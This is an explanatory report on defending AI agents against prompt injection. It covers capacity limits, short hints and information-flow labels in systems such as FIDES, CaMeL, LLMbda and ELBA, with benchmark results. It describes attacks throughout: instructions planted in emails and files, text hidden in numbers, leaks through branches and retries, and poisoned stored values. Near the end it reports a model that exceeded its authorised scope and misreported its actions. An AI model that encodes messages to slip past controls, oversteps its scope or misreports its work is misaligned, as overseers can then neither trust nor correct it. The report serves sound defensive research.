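3. It converts the answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other answer, a failure or a timeout becomes "unclear".
4. It returns that word to the agent and discards the model.

Even if an instruction on the page completely takes over the model reading it, the instruction can only change which of the three words the agent receives. The page therefore has at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58, bits of influence per call. Designs meant to contain a model that has its own aims limit it to similarly narrow answers.

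The figure holds only if the call's timing and failures reveal nothing beyond the word. If the agent could distinguish four delays, for example, it could receive 12 different signals, or 3.58 bits. Repeated questions increase the total, since twenty questions about one page allow 3<sup>20</sup> sequences of answers, or about 3.5 billion. The figure also assumes that the agent never opens the page itself, but nothing in L3M prevents it from doing so.

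Eisenach and colleagues use the same count in the other direction, to protect private data. One agent can read a company's source code but has no network access. It mails research questions to a second agent, which can search the web but can't see the code. If the first agent's messages always have a fixed total length of *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits about the code can get out, however much the second agent sends. The length has to be fixed because a variable length would itself carry information. L3M doesn't enforce this limit yet.

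L3M comes with machine-checked proofs about its permission checks, but they don't cover the accuracy of the reading model. As Eisenach and colleagues put it, "a wrong no is still wrong". Their experiments measure how restricting tools affects task success. On 37 command-line tasks, agents limited to actions that L3M could undo or had restricted in advance solved 27.0% within three attempts, compared with 41.7% for agents with access to a shell.

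### Why bits don't measure harm

In the reduced mailbox, the payment depends on a yes-or-no question, whether the category is "refund request", so one bit can release up to $50. If the shop raised its limit to $5,000, the same bit could release a hundred times as much, with no change in capacity. Most of the 3,322 bits in the original reply could vary without costing the shop anything.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much secret information leaks need not limit the harm, since a single bit may reveal the most damaging fact.

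Capacity is more useful for ruling out attacks that need many bits. A model has to name an order to send a refund to one particular stranger, and it has to write a web address to send a customer to a fraudulent website. The reduced format has no field for an order or a web address. The remaining 32 records still need individual review, and the shop has to work out possible losses in dollars separately.

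### Text hidden in numbers and lists

A number can carry an instruction if its digits encode text. If A is 01, B is 02 and so on, the word PAY becomes 160125, which fits in the mailbox's order number. An integer with no upper limit could hold a paragraph, and a list of 100 64-bit integers can hold 800 characters at one byte each.

Such a code is harmless if ordinary software only looks up the number, because 160125 either matches an order or doesn't. It becomes dangerous if a language model decodes the number and follows the message. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this, but they report no test of such an attack, so it is unclear how many numbers a hostile message would need.

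Even a sensible record can carry a surprising amount of information. Suppose the repair agent works on a project with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each. One suspicious place carries about 12 bits for the file, 3 for its role and 10 for each of the two line numbers, or 35 bits in total. Ten such places carry 350 bits, enough for more than 40 characters of text.

Builders can often reduce how much an output can carry without losing anything useful. They can give every number the narrowest range the task allows and every list a maximum length, and they can have code sort lists and remove duplicates. Jacob and colleagues' calendars have 63 one-hour slots, from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on seven days. A list of five slots in any order, with repeats allowed, can carry 29.9 bits. If code requires five different slots and sorts them, there are 7,028,847 possible lists, or 22.7 bits, and the acting model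 still receives the other person's free times.

### Short hints instead of a fixed menu

Some tasks need information that a format's designer didn't anticipate. For example, a customer might ask whether a new kettle's lid fits an older model, which none of the mailbox's eight templates covers. For such cases, *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets a small amount of free text through.

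Hu and colleagues' system has two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads the untrusted material. Only the Safe Agent, which never sees that material, can carry out actions with outside effects. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint about what to do next. Because the Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent already has, it can leave most things out of the hint. The system limits each hint to 100 characters, or 200 on AgentDojo.

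The main assumption is that a successful prompt injection against a current model needs more text than this. As further precautions, a detector, itself a prompted language model, blocks suspicious hints, and the Safe Agent's instructions describe hints as background information rather than commands.

Hu and colleagues compared Twin Agent with undefended agents and with two stricter designs, CaMeL and a dual design in which the quarantined model could send no information to the acting model.

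| Benchmark and model | System | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Dual design | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
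| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

On software repair, the hints recovered everything the dual design had lost. Jacob and colleagues' typed records had reduced successes by about a third with the same model, though on a slightly different set of bugs. On AgentDojo, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks but rose in the other three environments, so the average hides the loss. The comparison with CaMeL is also somewhat unfair, because Hu and colleagues cut its planner's attempts from ten to three to save money. They report its original utility as about 35%.

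These attacks used fixed texts that nobody had adapted to Twin Agent. For a harder test on software repair, Hu and colleagues used another model to improve hostile hints over 100 rounds. They then planted an instruction in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of these hints, which it did every time. At least one hostile hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57, or 4.7% of all tasks.

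Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, and none of the 55 runs led to the harmful action. They conclude that the failures were random. That is plausible, but an attacker who can send many bug reports could still succeed by chance. If every run had a 4.7% chance of failure, 55 runs without one would still happen about 7% of the time. The attack also didn't adapt while the agent was working, because testing that would have cost too much.

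Longer hints improved utility but also made attacks more successful. Hu and colleagues measured the effect on utility with only 20 tasks. Limits of 50 and 100 characters roughly doubled the cost per task compared with the undefended agent. The design has no formal guarantee, and it would become less safe if attackers found shorter injections that work.

A hint of 100 standard keyboard characters can carry up to 657 bits, more than a hundred times the capacity of the reduced mailbox record. The shop could still use such hints to answer product questions. One model would summarise the question in a hint, and a second would write the reply from the hint and the shop's product data, so the email could influence the reply only through the hint. The second model might still promise a refund, either by mistake or because of a hostile hint, so a person should approve these replies before the controller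 sends them.

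## Checking where a value came from before acting on it

A narrow format limits what a value can be, but an attacker may still choose among the values it allows. An order number looks the same whether it came from the shop's database or from a stranger's email. To tell the two apart, the program has to record where each value came from and keep that record as the value moves through the code. This technique, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s, and several recent agent systems use it to decide whether to allow an action.

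### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label marks a value as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), according to whether it depends on an untrusted source. When code computes a value from several others, the result is trusted only if every input was. With ⊔ for the combination of two labels:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

The same rule applies to a model call, as it does in TaintAWI, so the output takes the combined label of everything in the context. It also applies to a database lookup. If code looks up a price using an order number from an email, the result is untrusted even though the price is genuine, because the sender chose which price the code would find.

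Labels can also protect secrets. In one version that Costa and colleagues describe, a confidentiality label lists the people who may read a value. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Labels have no effect until code checks them. Costa and colleagues put the check immediately before each tool call and give two example policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and all its arguments are trusted. The second, a confidentiality policy, allows a call to send information only if every recipient may read it. It doesn't stop prompt injection by itself, since a hostile email could still trigger a call, but it limits what the call can reveal.

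Suppose a customer who paid $12 hides a line in an email that makes the mailbox's model return 50. The amount depends on the email, so it is labeled untrusted and the integrity policy blocks the payment. The policy would also block a payment of $12 that the model had read correctly from a legitimate email, because the decision is based on the amount's label, not its value. Much of the design work in these systems goes into allowing legitimate actions that this rule would block without also allowing the attacker's.

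### How FIDES hides, queries and endorses values

The simplest labelled agent is an ordinary agent loop that keeps one label for its whole context. Once the model reads one untrusted email, the context and every call the model later requests are labelled untrusted, so the agent can take no further consequential action in that conversation.

FIDES delays this by hiding values. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the context. It puts any field that would make the context less trusted into a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. In a list of emails, the planner might receive a trusted timestamp next to a variable name such as `#read_emails_0.subject`.

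If the planner then uses that name in a call, FIDES inserts the content together with its label. The call and its arguments can therefore have different labels. A policy for sending messages can require that the decision to send and the recipient both be trusted, but accept untrusted text in the body. Such a policy blocks an attack that the dual model pattern allows, in which an attacker chooses the email address stored in `$VAR`.

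Some tasks need the planner to know something about the hidden text. Costa and colleagues use the request to check three emails for a meeting and create a calendar event if there is one:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES hides the untrusted text in variables.
2. The planner has a quarantined model answer whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer must be true or false, and it goes into a new variable.
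3. The planner opens that variable. Its context now contains one untrusted yes-or-no value.
4. If the value is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the name of that variable.

Under a strict policy, the last call would fail because the planner has read an untrusted value. FIDES therefore lets a label include the value's type as well as its origin. A policy can refuse untrusted text but accept an untrusted true-or-false value, on the grounds that one bit can't contain an instruction.

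Endorsement is an explicit decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted for a stated use. It doesn't make the value correct. A false email can still cause the agent to create an event, and its details still come from that email. Whoever writes the endorsement should be able to explain what happens if the value is wrong and why that is acceptable.

### What the checks stopped and what they cost

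Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The planted instructions named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to call. After a manual review, the numbers of successful attacks were:

| System | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent loop | 152 | 0 |
| Planner that handles tool results only by name | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Hiding values prevented most of the attacks. With the checks off, the planner could still open a variable containing untrusted text and follow instructions in it. The planner that never opened a variable needed no checks, but it completed far fewer tasks.

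The zeros mean that no attack broke the policies, but attackers may have had some influence. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three attacks as successful against FIDES with checks on. When Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases, they excluded calls that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy permits (such as a Slack message without a link), and attacks that only changed some text.

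Costa and colleagues also had unusually good information for their labels, since they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A shop has no list of future attacks, and if it wrongly marks a field as trusted, the checks will let an attacker's value through.

Without any attack, GPT-4o completed these shares of the tasks:

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
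|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, checks off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary loop, checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES regained some of the task completions lost to the checks, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most of the calls and GPT-4o's trouble with variables only hindered the agent. With o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

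The tested version of FIDES left out constrained decoding, so these results don't show how well typed endorsement works.

### A refund based on the shop's own records

The mailbox's original payment used an untrusted order number and amount, which the model had read from the email. The card was also untrusted, even though it came from the shop's database, because the code had looked it up with that order number. Checking that the order exists wouldn't change the order number's label.

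Rather than endorse these values, the shop can take the sender's order and its price from its own records, as the mailbox with the reduced format already does. The revised program also requires that the warehouse has recorded the order as returned:

```
if out.category == "refund request":
    order = returned_order(email.sender) if email.sender_verified else None
    due = order.price - order.refunded if order else 0
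    if 0 < due <= 50:
        pay(order.card, due)
        send(email.sender, PAID)
    else:
        pass_to_person(email, out)
        send(email.sender, UNDER_REVIEW)
```

The function `returned_order` gives a result only if exactly one order fits. The values now have these labels:

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | The email, checked by the mail server | Trusted if the check succeeds |
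| Order and card | Shop and warehouse records | Trusted |
| Amount | Price in the shop's records, minus earlier refunds | Trusted |
| Category | The model's reading of the email | Untrusted |

The sender's address needs its own check because the code uses it to choose which orders to search. Costa and colleagues mention DMARC, a standard that helps mail servers detect forged sender addresses. If that check fails, the email goes to a person.

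The category is still untrusted, and the shop pays only if the category is "refund request". The shop can endorse it for one purpose, starting the search for a returned order. If the model returns "refund request" by mistake, the shop at worst pays a refund it already owes for goods it has back. The same endorsement would have been reckless in the first version, where the category triggered payment of an amount taken from the email.

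The change makes refunds slower for some honest customers. Someone whose $12 cup arrived broken has to send it back or wait for a person to review the claim. But a customer can no longer get $12 automatically by falsely claiming a cup arrived broken.

### How the branch not taken affects a value

Tracking labels through arguments is fairly easy. Conditions are harder, because they can affect a variable without any value being copied into it. Suppose another programmer at the shop writes:

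```
approved = True
needs_review = True
if says_damaged(email):
    needs_review = False
if needs_review:
    approved = False
if approved:
    pay(order.card, due)
```

The answer from `says_damaged` comes from a model that read the email, so it is untrusted. Suppose the label system works like CaMeL's, which marks a variable as affected only if the program takes the branch that changes it. The results are then:

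| | Model answers true | Model answers false |
|---|---|---|
| `needs_review` | False, untrusted | True, trusted |
| `approved` | True, trusted | False, trusted |
| Payment | Made | Not made |

If the model answers true, the program skips the line that would change `approved`. The variable keeps its first value and its trusted label, so the check before the payment passes, even though the model's answer alone determines whether the shop pays.

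*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that the same structure can leak a secret in CaMeL. In its example, the first condition tests whether a secret bank balance exceeds a threshold, and the last line emails an outsider. CaMeL would block an email sent directly from inside the first condition, but it allows this one because it still treats the variable in the last condition as public. J. S. Fenton described this trick in 1974.

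A system can prevent this by also labelling the program's current position. Everything the program does inside a branch with an untrusted condition then counts as depending on that condition. LLMbda, the small programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents, stops the program if code in such a branch tries to change a trusted conversation with the model. The same rule applied to variables would stop the shop's program at `needs_review = False`.

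*SPA* describes a system that assigns labels before anything runs. It gives both branches the condition's label, whichever one the program later takes, and it doesn't let later steps use a variable created inside a branch. A programmer can imitate this by hand by listing every variable that either branch could change and treating them all as untrusted afterwards.

Costa and colleagues chose not to block these indirect flows in FIDES because, they argue, full protection would rule out too many legitimate calls after an agent has read sensitive data. This is reasonable for some assistants, but reviewers of such a system have to check its conditions separately.

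### How retries leak one bit at a time

Stopping the program also reveals information. If it stops only when a secret balance is above $511, anyone who sees it stop learns that the balance is above $511. That one bit may not matter, but if the program restarts after each stop with a new threshold chosen from the last answer, each run reveals another bit. Ten runs are enough to find any whole-dollar balance from $0 to $1,023, because each run halves the range and 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. A 16-digit number would take 54 runs.

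Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL. Its interpreter tracks labels, but an ordinary Python loop surrounds the interpreter and retries after an error. The loop doesn't track labels, so each new attempt starts without the labels from the last one, even though it depends on how that one ended. CaMeL's developers knew that error messages could carry data, so they censor the messages, but this gives no formal guarantee.

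Both leaks can occur only in programs with a suitable structure. A planner that has read nothing hostile is unlikely to write code that searches for a bank balance, so the retry leak matters most if the planner itself is compromised. The branch problem can happen by accident, as in the shop example.

Agents can handle retries in several ways. SPA ends the request at the first failure instead of asking the planner for another plan. RANDORI, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, runs and repairs its program on artificial data, which can't contain an attack, before running it on the real data. A simpler controller can set a low limit on retries and label the fact that the last attempt failed, as it would any other value.

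### What the LLMbda theorem guarantees

Garby and colleagues prove a property called noninterference for LLMbda. It concerns an observer who can see only values up to a certain label, for example only trusted ones. If a program is run from two starting points that differ only in things this observer can't see, the observer will see the same results with the same probabilities, apart from differences caused by runs that never finish.

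In the mailbox example, someone who rewrites an email would be able to change untrusted results, and perhaps make the program stop, but not change trusted results. The theorem refers to probabilities because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time.

The exception for unfinished runs allows only a limited difference between the visible results from two starting points. Let d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> be the shares of runs that don't finish from each starting point. The statistical distance between the two sets of visible results, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, is at most (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub>)/2. If 2% of runs fail to finish in one case and 4% in the other, the distance is at most 0.03.

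The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running, and it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The interpreter that calls the model is the one the proof describes.

Several things remain outside it:

- The developer has to label each source correctly and put a check at each consequential action. The theorem can't detect a hostile source that the developer has labelled as trusted.
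- It assumes that all data sources are inside the program. In the tests, the bank account and its tools were simulated in LLMbda, whereas a real bank is a separate system.
- The integrity guarantee doesn't survive endorsement. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't cause a secret to leak, but nothing in the language prevents a planner from endorsing too much.

In LLMbda, each endorsement is at least a visible instruction in the code, so a reviewer can search for all of them.

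### Two successes in 1,296 attacked runs

To test RANDORI, Garby and colleagues combined each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with each of nine attacks. They ran each of the 144 combinations three times with each of three models, and the attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs.

That rate, about 0.15%, understates how often attacks get past the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. For example, a plan to summarise recent payments has no step that sends money. The isolated planner stops these attacks without any labels. The other 47 combinations test the labels, and attacks succeeded in two of their 423 runs.

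Both successes were with GPT-5.2 and the same combination, so that attack worked in two of its three attempts. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planner had endorsed the file's contents in advance, as the task more or less required. Labels can only block every payment based on the file or allow them all. Garby and colleagues report that the attack fails without endorsement, but their table of runs without it includes only the other two models, on which the attack had failed even with endorsement.

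They also ran CaMeL on the same tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack:

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| RANDORI without endorsement | – | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | – | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | – | 37.5% |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are around 20 points or more, so RANDORI and CaMeL without checks are roughly level. RANDORI's lead over CaMeL with checks is larger, but the comparison is uneven because RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its planner can endorse data. Endorsement seems to explain only part of the gap, since RANDORI with MiMo-v2.5 still completed 54.2% of the tasks without endorsement. CaMeL with checks also blocked every attack in the runs that finished.

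One of CaMeL's failures with its checks turned off shows why isolating the planner isn't enough. The planner was asked to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely, so it wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any of the tools. Although the planner had never seen the file, its program gave whoever wrote the file control of the whole account.

### Types checked before the program runs

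Labels usually stop a bad action while the program is running, but a type checker can reject some bad programs before they start. *Language-Based Agent Control* applies type checking to agents with a system called ELBA, which makes the model write programs in Haskell, a language with strict types.

The paper's first example is an agent that compiles bibliographies using only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines a type for trusted entries and hides the means of creating one, so a program can get a trusted entry only by fetching it from DBLP. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only trusted entries. If the model writes a program that tries to save an invented entry, the type checker rejects the program, and the model gets the error message and can try again.

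In a test with 100 topics, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. ELBA guarantees that its citations come from DBLP, but not that they suit the topic.

The shop could use the same technique for refunds:

```
find_return : VerifiedSender -> ReturnedOrder or nothing
pay         : ReturnedOrder  -> Payment
```

Only `find_return` can create a `ReturnedOrder`. A programmer who later tried to pay using a number from the model's output would get an error before the program handled any email. If labels were checked at run time instead, the same mistake might go unnoticed until a particular email triggered it, perhaps after the program had promised the customer a refund.

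Types can't settle everything in advance, because an agent may learn only while running which website or colleague a text came from. For information flow, ELBA therefore uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that attaches labels to values and checks them at run time. Types ensure that the program can act only through functions that check labels, and the labels determine what it can do with the actual data.

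The paper compares ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models from 2026. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks and CaMeL 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. Part of ELBA's advantage may come from its policies, which lower the agent's privileges to those of the source it has just read, rather than treating all outside text as equally untrusted. ELBA also lets a model choose its next step after reading data, whereas CaMeL fixes the program first. But ELBA took about three times as long.

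All four models resisted all of the benchmark's standard attacks, even with the policies off, so those attacks no longer show whether the policies work. The researchers therefore forced the models to fail. Whenever a model was about to read an attack, ELBA replaced the model's whole prompt with the text that contained it, so that the model received the attacker's instructions as its task. Each model faced 735 such attacks:

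| Model | Attacks resisted, no policies | Attacks resisted, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

AgentDojo counted 29 of the runs with policies as successful attacks. The researchers reviewed these by hand and found that the agent had only opened a fixed web address, which they didn't consider a security violation. This is stronger evidence for run-time labels than most benchmark results, because the labels don't depend on the model recognising an attack. But the agent completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks with the policies.

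### Keeping labels attached in storage and messages

A label protects a value only while it stays attached to that value. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, CaMeL could lose the label and treat the combined text as trusted. Labels are even easier to lose in databases and messages, because most have no field for them.

SPA addresses stored values. In its example, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The request is legitimate and the plan to pay is correct, but the stored account number is the attacker's.

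SPA stores three things for each result:

- the value itself, which the planner never sees
- its integrity and confidentiality labels
- a description for later planners, which includes the value's format, its meaning and the request that produced it

On Tuesday, the planner uses the description to choose the stored invoice and writes a plan that retrieves it. Retrieval restores Monday's labels, so the check rejects the plan if the payment tool requires a trusted account number. A summary of the invoice would keep the untrusted label, so summarising it before storing it wouldn't help an attacker.

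SPA's developers tested it on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, splitting each into two to five successive requests. With GPT-5.4 nano, attack success was 0.3% without label checks and 0.2% with them, while utility fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks rejected about 45% of all plans. At least two of the remaining successful attacks were scoring errors, because SPA had already rejected the plan.

The test can't settle whether label checks prevent enough attacks to justify the lost utility, although these figures look unfavorable. Attacks almost never succeeded even without the checks, and the developers acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of instructions that take effect in a later request. The utility loss is better established, and much of it comes from tasks in which the user wants the agent to act on outside information.

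If the shop lets its model write notes about customers, each note needs a label in the database showing its source. A field such as "verified customer" should be trusted only if code set it after a check. A note based on an email should still be untrusted a year later.

Messages between agents need the same care. The attack on the three-agent system in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* worked because nothing marked the planted part of a request as data. A safer message keeps the instruction separate from the data, carries each value with its label, and gives the receiving planner only the names of untrusted values.

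The receiving agent also has to be able to trust the labels. If an outside company's agent could mark its own messages as trusted, the label would be no more reliable than the message. The receiver should assign the label itself, based on who sent the message.

### When a trusted value is wrong

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. A warehouse worker might scan the wrong parcel and record a $48 kettle as returned while the customer still has it. In the revised mailbox, the order, the card and the amount would all have trusted labels, so the shop would pay the refund. A customer could also get a refund by sending back an empty box. The shop would have to catch such cases in the warehouse, for example by weighing parcels.

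An agent can also draw a poor conclusion from trusted data. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if a transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions because outsiders could write them. The agent decided from the trusted amounts and dates alone that a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. This broke no policy, but the agent hadn't opened the descriptions, which were the information most likely to explain the payment.

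The model itself can introduce an error. FIDES labels a model's answer by combining the labels of everything the model read, so if the model misreads the amount in a trusted order record, FIDES labels the wrong amount as trusted. The same would happen if the model returned a false amount on purpose. The mailbox avoids this by treating everything the model returns as untrusted, even when the email is genuine.

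## Allowing for a model that errs or pursues its own aims

A programmer wrote the mailbox's control flow, so the mailbox can treat everything its model returns as untrusted. Many defences for more flexible agents rely on a planner to write the steps and assume that the planner is trustworthy. Costa and colleagues make this assumption in FIDES, although they expect models to make mistakes even on clean data.

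### What a planner controls before any check

Suppose the shop's owner asks a planner to refund everyone who bought a recalled kettle. The recall covers 50 kettles from one production run, which cost $48 each. The planner writes:

```
for order in orders(product="kettle"):
    pay(order.card, order.price)
```

The shop has sold 600 of these kettles, so the program pays out $28,800 instead of $2,400. The planner had read only the owner's request, and the orders and cards came from the shop's database, so every value is labeled trusted and the check before each payment passes. The mistake was already in the plan before the program fetched any data.

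If the planner is untrusted, its output is labeled untrusted even if everything it read was trusted, so every call in a model-written plan depends on an untrusted decision. A policy that requires trusted decisions then blocks all 600 refunds, including the 50 that the shop owes, and the labels can't distinguish those 50 from the rest.

If the planner errs or pursues its own aims, the protections that remain are the ones it can't write or change. COBRA's limits don't protect against this because the planner assigns them, so a planner that adds a wrong payment can also permit it. Similarly, RANDORI's planner can endorse whatever data its program needs. In ELBA, the developer defines the types, so the planner can't loosen them. GitHub designed its staging code for an agent that misbehaves. A model checker like CaMeLoT's is also still useful if a person wrote the rules.

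None of these would detect that the kettle program ignores the production run. To catch that, the shop needs a simpler check, such as code that adds up the planned refunds and shows the owner "600 refunds, $28,800" before the first payment. The mailbox needs care too. If the shop had a model write the controller and nobody reviewed the code, that model would be an untrusted planner.

### An omission and a steady bias

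Suppose the shop asks its model for a two-sentence summary of each claim that goes to the staff. A customer writes that a $150 mixer arrived cracked, and mentions in the last paragraph that the courier has already paid them $150. The summary includes the damage and the price but leaves out the courier's payment. Everything in it is true, but an employee who relies on it approves a second $150 payment.

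This summary would pass a check for false statements. Asking for the decisive fact by name helps. If the record had a field for "already compensated by someone else", with the values yes, no and unclear, the model couldn't silently skip it. The model could still return the wrong value, but a spot check against the email would reveal that. The shop can only ask for facts it has thought of, though, so the staff still need to read the email.

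A small bias is harder to see, because it becomes serious only when repeated. In the mailbox's first version, the model returned the refund amounts. If it misread 400 refunds by $2 each, too high or too low at random, most of the errors would cancel out, and the day's total would typically be wrong by about $40 (2 × √400). If it always read $2 too high, the total would be wrong by $800.

The revised mailbox takes amounts from the shop's records, but the model still chooses each email's category, and those choices can be biased. Say 400 of the day's 1,000 emails are valid claims for returned orders, worth $20 on average, and the model labels 20 of them delivery questions, perhaps because customers writing in a second language rarely use the word "refund". The controller sends these customers a notice that it hasn't treated their email as a refund request. If half of them give up, the shop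 keeps $200 a day that it owes them, or $73,000 a year. Each of the 20 decisions follows the required format, stays within the limits and looks like an ordinary mistake.

The bias is also hard to detect from the daily count. It lowers the number of refund requests from 400 to 380, but the count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 15. Over 30 days the shortfall grows to 600, against a standard deviation of about 85. A shortfall that large would be hard to miss, provided the shop knows what the total should have been.

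The shop has a better check that doesn't use the model. Code can list every order that the warehouse recorded as returned but the shop hasn't refunded within two weeks, and pass the list to the staff. It would find the 20 missing refunds whether the model had misread the emails or had learned in training to prefer keeping the shop's money. It would miss customers who were owed a refund but hadn't sent anything back.

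### Two models that share an error

Another common precaution is to check the answer with a second model. Suppose the mailbox's model gets the category wrong for 50 of the 1,000 emails, and the shop adds a second call and has a person review every email on which the two calls disagree. Suppose also that the second call is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the first, with its errors spread evenly over the three wrong categories. It will then repeat the first call's wrong answer less than once a day on average (50 × 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 0.8), and a person will see the other errors, about 49 a day.

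A copy of the same model with the same instructions won't err independently of the first call. Suppose it is also wrong on 60% of the emails the first call got wrong, and picks the same wrong category in 87% of those cases. Then 26 of the 50 errors get through.

The 60% is invented, but the 87% was measured. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 95% of the time.

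*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that combines the two quantities in the mailbox example. The measure is the share of answer pairs in which both answers are wrong in the same way, out of all pairs with at least one wrong answer. It would be just under 1% for the independent calls and 37% for the copies. A shop could calculate it from a few hundred emails that its staff have already sorted.

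Using another company's model for the check may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a public collection of model tests, the rate was 97% for two related Llama models. It was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, two models with no publicly stated connection. More accurate models tended to share more errors, so replacing both models with better ones might reduce mistakes but let a larger share of them past the check.

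Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the errors of each pair had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left it at 0.78. If *n* forecasts have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

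(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

Averaging three forecasts reduces the variance by only 15% if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with 53% if the correlation is 0.2. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from research published in 2014. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

None of these tests resembles sorting a shop's mail, so the exact percentages don't carry over. But the tests are still a good reason not to multiply two error rates without measuring how often the errors coincide. A second source of information is usually more useful than a second opinion on the same email. The warehouse's list of returned orders, for example, doesn't depend on the email, so the model's misreading of the email can't affect it.

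### A model that exceeded its scope

Besides making mistakes, a model may act beyond its authority. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

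The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within scope. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression. The three articles give no rates for either behaviour. The findings also don't establish that the model had its own aim, because excessive persistence with the user's task could look the same.

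A bounded component couldn't have used those external tools, since it has none. It could still have given a false report, because a report is only text, so the controller should keep its own record of every payment and message rather than rely on a model's account. If a model did the planning, it could also exceed its scope by adding a step to the plan.

### Systems that only answer questions

Before today's language models existed, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles, AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions, in *Thinking inside the box*. They found that even this narrow role raises considerable control problems. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites their argument that isolating an oracle offers little safety if its aims conflict with those of its users.

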